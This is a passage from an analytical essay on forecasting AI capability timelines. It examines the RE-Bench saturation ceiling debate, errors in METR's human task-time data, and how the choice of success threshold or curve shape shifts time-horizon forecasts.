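titotal didn't believe this result, but used it to argue that the early scores could not fix a ceiling and that Lifland and Jurkovic had simply guessed theirs. They had reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the saturation date by only about half a year. titotal replied that they had tried only ceilings well above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 the model would never saturate the benchmark.

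The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defended the choice of ceiling, which the group had based on METR's estimates and on scores people had already achieved. The group considered this kind of judgement a normal part of statistical modelling. In an earlier comment, Lifland had argued that a curve with a maximum of 0.5 deserves no weight because reference solutions score 1.

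Lifland is right about the unconstrained fit. It lets a handful of AI scores set the ceiling, which ignores good evidence from human performance. The reference solutions score 1 by definition, and some human attempts had scored well above that. But titotal is also right that the AI scores could not have justified a ceiling of 2.0, or any other, so the number had to be based on something else.

METR's estimates suggest a lower ceiling than the one Lifland and Jurkovic used. The midpoints that Lifland and Jurkovic quoted average 1.67, and Epoch AI calculated an average maximum of 1.82 across all seven problems. They did not explain why their own ceiling was higher. Their distribution gave only about a 9% probability to a ceiling below 1.67 and about 2% to one below 1.5, which would make saturation impossible.

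A rough calculation shows how much the ceiling matters. Suppose the record was 0.6 at the end of 2024, and a curve with a ceiling of 2.0 reaches 1.5 in mid-2026. The table changes only the ceiling and keeps the growth in the odds relative to the ceiling the same.

| Ceiling | Date of a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | April 2026 |
| 2.0 | Mid-2026 |
| 1.82 | September 2026 |
| 1.75 | November 2026 |
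| 1.67 | February 2027 |
| 1.55 | December 2027 |
| 1.5 or lower | Never |

Refitting each curve to the earlier scores would narrow these differences a little, because a lower ceiling makes past growth in the odds look faster. The date would still move only modestly within the range that Lifland and Jurkovic tested, but very quickly as the ceiling approaches 1.5. Both sides were therefore right about sensitivity, but over different ranges. Using METR's average instead of 2.0 would have delayed saturation by about seven months. The resulting date is close to 31 March 2027, the median forecast of the 13 people who answered Metaculus' *When will a score of 1.5 be first reached in RE-Bench?* (2025).

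### How much the ceiling moved the final date

The ceiling had no direct effect on the final date, because the simulation never used the fitted curve. titotal found that the code took the saturation date from ranges the forecasters had entered by hand. Lifland and FutureSearch used an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic used one from August 2025 to November 2026. The AI Futures Project answered that the curve had informed these ranges, and that Lifland had widened the range because the fit understated the uncertainty. It agreed that the original text had not made this fully clear and added a clarifying sentence.

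The saturation date did matter. According to titotal, the median wait for saturation was about 1.8 years with Lifland's range and one year with Jurkovic's. Lifland's 1.8 years is about half of the 44 months between April 2025 and December 2028. It would be about a third if all the research were done at the pace of 2024, but the simulation has AI speeding up research during the later stages, which shortens them.

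If the simulation had used the curve directly, a delay in saturation would have delayed the final date by about the same amount. Lowering the ceiling from 2.0 to 1.67 would then have moved Lifland's median from December 2028 to about the middle of 2029. The gap estimates had a much larger effect. FutureSearch used the same saturation range as Lifland but estimated the gaps at 75 months instead of 42, and its median was about four years later. Lifland's range for the feedback gap alone spans 44 months. titotal found that removing the assumed speed-ups from AI research assistance delayed Lifland's median by four years, about the same effect as replacing Lifland's gaps with FutureSearch's.

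titotal also questioned why the method used RE-Bench at all. METR's time horizon data already described what AI could do in 2025, but the simulation skipped ahead to the saturation date and guessed the time horizon and doubling time at that point. If saturation came late, the simulated time horizon could stand still for nearly two years and then start growing again. The AI Futures Project basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, blamed time pressure, and left it out of its next model.

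### What later models scored

Respondents to the AI Digest survey covered in the previous section also forecast the top RE-Bench score at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 1.1, and Epoch AI reports a result of 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. A few respondents had predicted more than 1.82, apparently without considering that the benchmark might have a maximum. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that two of the group's staff, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worse on this question than on any other because they had expected faster progress. But 1.13 may understate what AI could do by then, since Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

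In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported an average score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. A logistic curve through 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.27 in February 2026 reaches 1.5 in August 2026 if the ceiling is 2.0, and in late October if it is 1.67. These scores come from different setups and possibly different sets of problems, so the dates are rough, but both fall within the original forecast of "sometime in 2026". The new score also rules out any curve that levels off near 0.5, but not titotal's hypothetical ceiling of 1.4.

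Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, improved more. METR includes RE-Bench problems in its time horizon suite, where it grades them pass or fail. Opus 4.6 passed four of these problems 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's published records, gives overall pass rates of 97% for Opus 4.6, 62% for Opus 4.5 and 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

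By that measure, Opus 4.6 had saturated RE-Bench by early 2026. But METR's pass mark is roughly the level of the human experts, so a passing solution could score 1.1 or 1.6. Pass rates and average scores can also differ widely. Gemini 3 Pro averaged above 1 in Google's tests but passed only 35% of its attempts in METR's. Opus 4.6 would probably have scored well above Gemini 3 Pro under the same conditions, and may already have been close to 1.5. If so, the forecast saturation date was about right or slightly late.

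The high scores could reflect memorisation, because the RE-Bench problems and their solutions are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. Opus 4.6 also does especially well on other problems where the aim is to make something run faster or score higher.

Even an accurate saturation date would not make the date for a superhuman coder accurate, because the forecast also assumed what time horizon a model would have at saturation. METR estimates the 80% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over an hour. The benchmarks-and-gaps method measures task length by how long top experts would take, which the AI Futures Project thinks might shorten METR's horizons by a factor of five, to about 15 minutes for Opus 4.6. Lifland had expected about 2.5 hours at saturation, with an 80% range of half an hour to 15 hours. If Opus 4.6 did saturate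 the benchmark, its horizon was more than three doublings short of Lifland's estimate, which adds about ten months to the forecast at three months per doubling. That is more than the seven-month difference between using a ceiling of 2.0 and one of 1.67.

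## Human completion times as the measure of task difficulty

METR expresses time horizons in hours of human work, so mistakes in its human timing data carry over into every forecast that uses the horizons. The data are weakest for tasks that take a day or more, and those tasks have the most influence on the newest models' horizons.

### Why few long tasks have measured times

METR pays contractors to attempt its tasks with the same tools as the AI agents. Kwa and colleagues recorded the contractors' screens to prevent cheating, and offered bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than other people. Even so, only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. METR's staff attempted the tasks that take under a minute, and succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts.

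METR therefore needs about two attempts for each usable time, and each attempt at a long task takes a skilled professional at least a day. TH1.1 has 26 tasks of eight hours or more that have no measured time. At the same success rate, getting three successful times for each would take about 150 attempts. If each attempt lasted eight hours, the total would be 1,200 hours, nearly half the time METR spent on all the baselines in the original study. The true total is probably higher, since people are likely to fail more often on day-long tasks.

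Some tasks also have no measured human completion time. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry explained that METR asked nobody to try some of these tasks, nobody chose to try others, and everyone who tried the rest failed. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, the number of long tasks rose from 14 to 31, but the number of long tasks with measured times fell from six to five.

Even those five may not be ordinary timings. They may be the RE-Bench tasks, since RE-Bench contributes exactly five tasks to TH1.1. METR told people to get the best score they could on RE-Bench, and it counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long. The pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. *WeirdML time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, points out that these people could use AI assistance. Assistance would normally shorten task times, but because the RE-Bench times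 are fixed, it would have raised the pass mark instead. Either effect makes AI models look weaker and pushes forecasts later.

When METR's researchers have to estimate a task's length, they may consult an expert, draw on similar tasks, or use a quality-assurance run, in which someone tries the task without following the strict timing rules. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all tasks in TH1.1 rely on such estimates, including 84% of tasks of eight hours or more.

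### How METR's conventions change task lengths

When METR has several attempts at a task, it drops those that people abandoned and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. Suppose four engineers would need 5, 8, 12 and 20 hours to finish a task, but the two slower ones give up after ten hours. METR's estimate would be the geometric mean of 5 and 8, which is 6.3 hours. If all four had finished, the geometric mean would have been 9.9 hours and the ordinary average 11.3.

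Thomas Kwa, who co-led the original study, reviewed these choices in a January 2026 note for METR. Kwa thought that different conventions could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25:

- **Geometric mean:** Using the ordinary average would raise the average task length by about 25%.
- **Failed attempts:** METR could use survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, to treat a failed ten-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than ten hours. This would make tasks longer, though Kwa did not estimate by how much. METR leaves failures out because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.
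- **Choice of people:** Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish faster than METR's contractors. Kwa gave no figure for this either.

The first two conventions make tasks look shorter, which lowers the measured horizons and makes the forecast dates too late. Using contractors makes tasks look longer, and the forecast dates too early, if the forecaster wants to measure tasks in hours of experienced staff time.

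That last effect could be large. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as its maintainers did. The AI agents' results were in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. However, the experiment covered only five issues, and the gap may be smaller on month-long projects because a newcomer has time to learn the code.

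The contractors may also have had too little reason to persist with the longest tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, another LessWrong post, estimates the task length at which an AI model's success rate falls to the human rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's data gave the absurd figure in the title. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the result would drop to 35.9 minutes. METR's definition is much less fragile because it uses the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, regardless of how often people succeed.

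### Why errors make the longest tasks look too long

Barry estimated how accurate the task lengths are. For measured times, Barry compared different people's successful attempts at the same task. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. For researchers' estimates, Barry used tasks where someone had guessed the length before people completed them, and about 80% of the guesses fell within a factor of four.

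Averaging reduces the error in measured times, but not in a researcher's estimate. With two successful attempts, 80% of the averages should lie within a factor of about two of the true length. The factor of four for estimates may be too optimistic for the hardest tasks, since Barry could only check estimates for tasks that somebody had finished.

Random errors in completion times have a systematic effect at the top of the range, because some shorter tasks are wrongly listed there. Suppose 20 tasks really take six hours each. With errors as large as Barry found, researchers would list about five of them at 12 hours or more, including about two at 24 hours or more. If the suite contains few tasks that really take 24 hours, these mislabelled ones will make up a large share of its "24-hour" tasks.

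If tasks that take humans six hours are recorded as taking 24, an AI model that can do six hours of work will pass many of them, and its estimated time horizon will be too long. A weak model would fail these tasks at either length, so its estimated horizon barely changes. The error therefore makes the newest models look better compared with older ones.

### Estimating what the horizons would be without the errors

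Nobody knows the true task lengths, so Barry could not remove the errors directly and instead used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). This method adds more noise to the data, measures how the results change, and extrapolates back to estimate the results without the errors.

Barry multiplied the task lengths by random factors, recalculated the horizons, and repeated this 200 times at each level of added noise. The average horizon of a strong model rose as the noise increased. Barry described the rise with the formula:

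h(λ) = h · e^(bλ)

Here h is the published horizon, λ is the amount of added noise, and b measures how strongly the horizon responds to that noise. When λ is 1, the added noise has the same variance as the noise already in the data. In theory, setting λ to −1 removes the original noise and leaves a horizon of h · e^(−b).

The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, compared with a published figure of just under 12 hours. This implies that adding as much noise as the data already contained made the horizon about 57% longer on average. Barry got corrected horizons between 6.8 and 7.9 hours with three other formulas for the success curve.

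The correction is very uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the data. In individual simulations, doubling the noise increased the 50% horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Inverting those results gives a range of 0% to 60% around Barry's rough estimate of a 30% reduction for the best models. The errors made little difference to the 50% horizons of models older than Claude Opus 4.5.

Barry also ran a simpler test, capping every task length at eight hours. Several tasks probably do take that long, so the cap should remove the worst overestimates without relying on a statistical model. It lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons remained above eight hours, which Barry took as a sign that the long horizons were not due to a few greatly overestimated tasks. The total error could be larger, because the cap doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour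 task listed as six hours.

### Counting failed attempts

METR's analysis treats each human completion time as exact. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons and the doubling time. This made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider, a modest change because they were already very wide.

Counting failed attempts had a larger effect, raising horizons by 28% to 47%. If that range reflects differences between AI models, the most affected model's horizon rose only about 15% relative to the least affected one's, or a fifth of a doubling. The doubling time would then hardly change, which fits the shifts of under 10% that ErnestScribbler found. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a 10% error would still move a forecast seven doublings ahead by about three months.

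ErnestScribbler bases the factor of 2.3 for a systematic error on how much people's completion times typically differ. Barry's figures imply that these times typically differ by a factor of about 2.2, so the two analyses broadly agree.

The table below converts these results into months, assuming that the doubling time and the forecaster's target stay the same. The last two columns use METR's doubling times for models released since 2023 and since 2024.

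| Change to METR's method or data | Effect on horizons | METR-based forecast is | Shift at 131 days per doubling | Shift at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the ordinary average | +25% | Late | 1.4 months | 0.9 months |
| Count failed attempts | +28% to +47% | Late | 1.5 to 2.4 months | 1.0 to 1.6 months |
| Cap tasks at eight hours | −10% to −15% | Early | 0.7 to 1.0 months | 0.4 to 0.7 months |
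| Remove noise with SIMEX | −30% (0% to −60%) | Early | 2.2 months (0 to 5.7) | 1.5 months (0 to 3.8) |
| Correct a shared error as large as the typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | Late or early | 5.2 months | 3.5 months |
| Use maintainers' hours instead of contractors' | 5 to 18 times shorter | Early | 10 to 18 months | 7 to 12 months |

For the best models, the corrections for noise and failed attempts roughly cancel. Lowering a horizon by 30% and then raising it by 28% to 47% leaves it between 10% shorter and 3% longer. Only the correction for the difference between contractors and maintainers shifts the forecast date by more than six months, and it does not apply if the forecaster wants to know when AI can replace a newly hired contractor.

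### Human time and difficulty for AI

Even perfect timing would not guarantee that a task twice as long is harder for AI by a consistent amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Applied to METR's data, the basic equation is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

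Here p is the probability that an AI system completes a task, α is the system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β controls how strongly difficulty affects success. METR in effect assumes that θ rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to be nonlinear, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises with human time, comes from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also tested their approach on groups of tasks they had not used to fit it. It predicted success better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures, mostly because it was more accurate for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

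METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes benchmarks from its main analysis when human completion time is too weak a guide to difficulty. A benchmark is excluded if, for most models, doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. On METR's own tasks the average increase is about 80%, so the suite passes easily. But the rule applies to a whole benchmark, so a benchmark can pass even if longer tasks are no harder than shorter ones across the middle of its range.

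The flat stretch matters for forecasts because leading models crossed it in 2023 and 2024, near the start of the trends that forecasters now extend. Suppose the horizon doubles every 200 days, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it grows four times as fast because the tasks are almost equally difficult. A trend measured from 3.5 to 320 minutes would then give a doubling time of about 129 days. A forecaster who used that trend to predict when the horizon would go from 16 to 2,000 hours would give a date about 16 months too early.

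METR's published horizons mostly avoid this problem because its straight-line assumption happens to spread the improvement evenly across the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores (α), plotted on a suitable scale, almost exactly match METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of the time they take humans. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

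That supports the trend but leaves forecasts for 2,000-hour tasks uncertain, because they assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. If difficulty were flat again between 30 and 450 hours, AI could get through that range almost at once, and a forecast that assumed steady growth would give a date up to 17 months too late. If difficulty rose faster than assumed, the date would be too early. Nobody has the data to say which is more likely.

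### Do timing errors average out?

Kwa defends the trend mainly by arguing that METR's tasks span a 10,000-fold range of lengths, which reduces the effect of even those errors that grow with task length. Adding random errors to the human times also made little difference in the original analysis.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the original paper, gives another reason for confidence in the trend. Different models attempt the same tasks, so if a suite happens to contain unusually easy ones, all the models' horizons rise together. The slope of the trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon.

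METR also found exponential growth on benchmarks in other fields. Nathan Witkin, who wrote Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, does not accept this as independent support. In a reply on Transformer, Witkin argued that many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times, so they may share METR's errors, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them.

These defences work best for the long-run trend. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR's researchers consistently overestimate or underestimate how long those tasks take, they could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Cotra likewise treats the newest horizons as much noisier because the times for so many of the long tasks are guesses.

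Barry's correction shows how large this effect could be. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), about two hours for o3 (April 2025) and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). It doubled every 138 days on average between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, but every 115 days between o3 and Opus 4.6, which looks like an acceleration.

If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling times become 151 days and 154 days, and the acceleration disappears. A forecaster who started from 12 hours and used the 115-day doubling time would expect a 2,000-hour horizon 13 months sooner than one who used the corrected figures. About 10 of those months come from the difference in doubling time, so correcting only the starting horizon would leave most of the gap in place.

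This calculation depends on only three models, and the correction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. It shows that a plausible error in the long tasks could produce an acceleration as large as the one measured, but not that the acceleration was false. Cunningham's concern is therefore a good reason to distrust doubling times based on about a year of data, while Kwa's defence still holds for the trend since 2019.

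The error would go the other way if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. Suppose this shortened completion times for 16-hour tasks by a factor of 2.3 relative to one-minute tasks, with proportionate effects for tasks of intermediate length. The true doubling time would then be about 117 days instead of 131, and a forecast of when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, starting from a measured 16 hours, would be about eight months too late. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

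## Success thresholds: why 50%, 80% and 99% give different dates

A model's time horizon depends on the success threshold, which is the probability of success at which a forecaster reads the model's curve. This would be true even if METR knew exactly how long every task takes people. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success, but some work needs a higher success rate, and a higher threshold gives a later forecast date.

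### Converting a 50% horizon to another threshold

METR's curve gives a model's odds of success on a task of length t as (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), so:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Solving for t gives the p-horizon, the task length at which the predicted probability of success is p:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

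At 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the formula returns h. At 80%, the bracket equals one quarter, so the horizon shrinks by a factor of 4^(1/β).

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 hour 10 minutes as the 80% horizon of the most advanced model at the time. The first figure is 10.3 times the second, which implies a β of about 0.6. The table applies the formula to other thresholds and converts the results into delays, assuming horizons double every four months.

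| Success threshold | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Delay compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 0 | None |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 3.4 | 13 months |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5.3 | 21 months |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 7.1 | 29 months |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 11.1 | 45 months |

In general, the delay is (D/β) · log2(p/(1 − p)), where D is the doubling time. Like the constant errors described earlier, the delay is the same for every target as long as β stays constant.

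The right threshold depends on how easily someone can check the work. If a program can test the result in seconds, a model that succeeds half the time may be useful, because the user can run it again. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, estimated that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Kwa also warned that human work falls by less than the failure rate does, since the remaining failures are probably more complicated to fix.

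### Why the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement

METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so evidence from one part of the range changes the whole curve. Kwa points out that if a model improves on hard tasks that it passes about 20% of the time, its fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on easier tasks.

METR first reported a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. A forecaster would therefore have seen a large advance using the 50% horizon but almost none using the 80% horizon.

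Part of such a gap can come from stray failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the fitted curve, as the first section explained. They have this much influence because, when METR's software searches for the likeliest curve, it counts a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% ten times as heavily as a failure on one with a predicted rate of 50%. METR's suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

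In the METR note of March 2026, Alexander Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. With those figures, β is close to 1, and using the 80% threshold instead of 50% delays a forecast by eight or nine months rather than 13.

The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected that month had a similar effect. The software penalized large values of β, a standard technique called regularization, and this made every curve too flat. The flatter curves raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so the 50% trend looked slightly too steep. They also lowered every model's 80% horizon. The largest correction to a recent model's 50% horizon was 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or just over a month at four months per doubling.

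Barry then tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. One capped the success rate at 99.5% to allow for occasional blunders on trivial tasks. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly or drew a smooth line through the results without assuming a formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR's usual curve may therefore make 50% forecasts up to two and a half months early and 80% forecasts up to four months late.

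Barry compared the methods by repeatedly hiding a family of similar tasks, fitting the curves to the rest and checking the predictions against the hidden results. A logistic curve with the same slope, β, for all models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of them.

With a common slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so the 80% horizon adds no information about which models are better or how fast they are improving. Under this method, Barry's results imply that Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes. Because of this gap, forecasts that use the 80% threshold give dates nine or ten months later than those that use the 50% threshold.

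In a separate dispute, Jonas Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are too long by a factor of about ten. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty will do worse on a randomly chosen task of the same length, because the hard tasks lower its success rate more than the easy ones raise it. At a 50% success rate, the two effects cancel.

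Moss calculated that this would change forecasts by no more than about a year, but the effect is larger in the version with a straight-line trend. In that version, the forecast date for 80% success on one-month tasks is February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and October 2030 for randomly chosen ones. The gap is also 20 months for 125-year tasks. Moss used 125 years as the horizon needed for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

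Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so its slope already reflects much of this variation. Moss conceded that METR's figure does not describe a task of average difficulty. Barry's own similar statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best models. Barry suspected that much of the disagreement came from tasks with no measured human time, because Moss's method treats errors in researchers' estimates as real differences in difficulty. The two analyses still differ by a factor of about 20. At four months per doubling, that is about 17 months, which is more than the usual gap between the 50% and 80% dates.

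### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

The formula gives a 99% horizon for any model, but METR does not publish one. Kwa estimated that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, while TH1.1 has only 228 tasks in total. Even 300 tasks would still leave some uncertainty, since a model with a true success rate of 99% would pass all of them about one time in 20.

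The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them are broken, no model can score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon is zero. This grader ceiling hardly affects the 50% horizon. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people accurately.

The extrapolated 99% horizon means little, as a comparison over time shows. In May 2025, when the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) calculated that their 99% horizon was under a minute. METR's formula gives about 36 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon 12 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the same formula gives it a 99% horizon of only 19 seconds.

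The flatter curve fitted to Opus 4.6 is a likelier explanation for this than AI becoming less dependable on very short tasks during a year of rapid progress. If Opus 4.6 has the same β as other models, its 99% horizon is about two minutes.

### Failure rates that stay constant or fall

Some researchers have tried to get around the shortage of data with a theory of why AI agents fail. They borrow the hazard rate from survival analysis. Here it means the chance that an agent goes wrong in the next minute of a task if it hasn't already, with minutes measured in human working time.

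In the simplest version, the hazard rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. The probability of success then halves with each additional stretch of length h:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Under a constant-hazard model, where the chance of failing per unit of task time stays the same, the 50% horizon is a half-life and determines the rest of the curve. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. For Opus 4.6, that gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of 10 minutes, which is much more optimistic than METR's curve. METR's 80% horizon is only 1 hour 10 minutes, so the constant-hazard model is easy to reject in this case.

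The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped this model in February 2026, having earlier proposed it as a starting assumption. The change followed a reanalysis of METR's data by Hamilton (2026), who used a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ is 1, but if κ is below 1 it falls over the course of a task, so an agent that has survived the early part is less likely to fail later. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for METR's human baseliners. His estimates were below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord that the hazard falls.

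When the hazard rate falls over the course of a task, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones. Their high-reliability horizons are therefore shorter than the model predicts, and forecasts based on it give dates that are too early.

Choosing between the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve is much harder. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven of 14 models. The two curves are nearly identical between 20% and 80% success and separate only near the extremes. Ord reported that the Weibull 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic one, a difference of 17 months if horizons double every four months. Hamilton thought it could take 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks or more to tell such curves apart.

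The next table compares four curves for Opus 4.6. The first three follow from the results in Barry's note, and the last assumes a half-life of 12 hours.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Logistic, common slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Weibull | 11 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes | 8 seconds |
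| Constant hazard | 12 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes | 10 minutes |

For this model, the Weibull curve shortens the 99% horizon by a factor of about 2.4, not 20, so the size of the disagreement also varies. Among the three fitted curves, the 50% horizons differ by a factor of 1.4 and the 99% horizons by a factor of 16. The choice of curve alone therefore shifts the 99% date by 16 months.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, challenged the practice of inferring hazard rates from curves of success against task length. Such a curve combines many different tasks, and differences between them can look like a falling hazard. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent badly and have a half-life of one hour, while the other half suit it well and have a half-life of 100 hours. The hazard is constant within each kind of task. But at ten hours nearly all the remaining successes are on tasks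 that suit the agent, so the combined hazard is less than one-fortieth of its initial value.

Zhao proved that any logistic curve with a β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. The β of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise during a task. Hamilton's values of κ are equally compatible with all three, so they don't show that agents recover from early difficulties. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible in advance. If it seemed plausible because of assumptions about how individual tasks unfold, Zhao's result removes much of the reason to prefer the Weibull curve's shorter 99% horizons.

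### Requiring success every time

A 50% success rate can mean that a model passes every task half the time, or that it always passes half the tasks and always fails the others. METR found that on tasks taking between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that across all models, 83% of sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all fails, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

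Because of this consistency, requiring repeated success delays forecasts less than one might expect. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that estimated the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. This length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which delays a forecast by about five months if horizons double every four months. Under Zhao's model, if each task had a constant hazard, the horizon would be four times shorter and the delay would be eight months.

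Zhao used the same idea to estimate how hazards change within tasks. Two agents with identical success curves can differ in how often they pass the same task twice, depending on the hazard. Zhao's main tests found no evidence that hazards fall as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results suggested that hazards rise, at least over part of the range.

The finding is fragile, though, because the evidence for rising hazards disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only TH1.1 tasks with measured human times. The finding also depends on the assumption that a two-hour task works like the first two hours of a longer one. The same data would appear if tasks got harder for AI faster than they got longer for people. Researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task to tell which explanation is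 right.

A stricter pass criterion substantially lowers scores even on elementary tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

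Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, since four independent attempts with a 97% chance each will all succeed only 89% of the time. But the choice of criterion still changes the forecast of when AI will score 95% on easy questions. The best models have already done so on one try. When consistency is required, they score 86%, and their odds of success would have to triple to reach 95%.

The success criterion also determines whether a test can separate models. All 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compared scored at least 98.5% when only their best result from several tries counted. When consistency was required, their scores ranged from 19% to 92%. These figures probably overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted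 for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about software work.

### Using human performance as the threshold

People also succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR's baseliners had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than the 137 minutes METR originally measured for GPT-5. The curve fitted to their results implies that they would complete a 167-hour task, about one working month, about 7% of the time. A forecaster who waits for AI to reach 50% on month-long tasks is therefore asking for far more than METR's baseliners could do.

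The LessWrong post that gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes proposes replacing the fixed threshold with the point where the human and AI success curves cross. The task length t* at that point is:

log2(t*) = (a − a_H)/(b − b_H)

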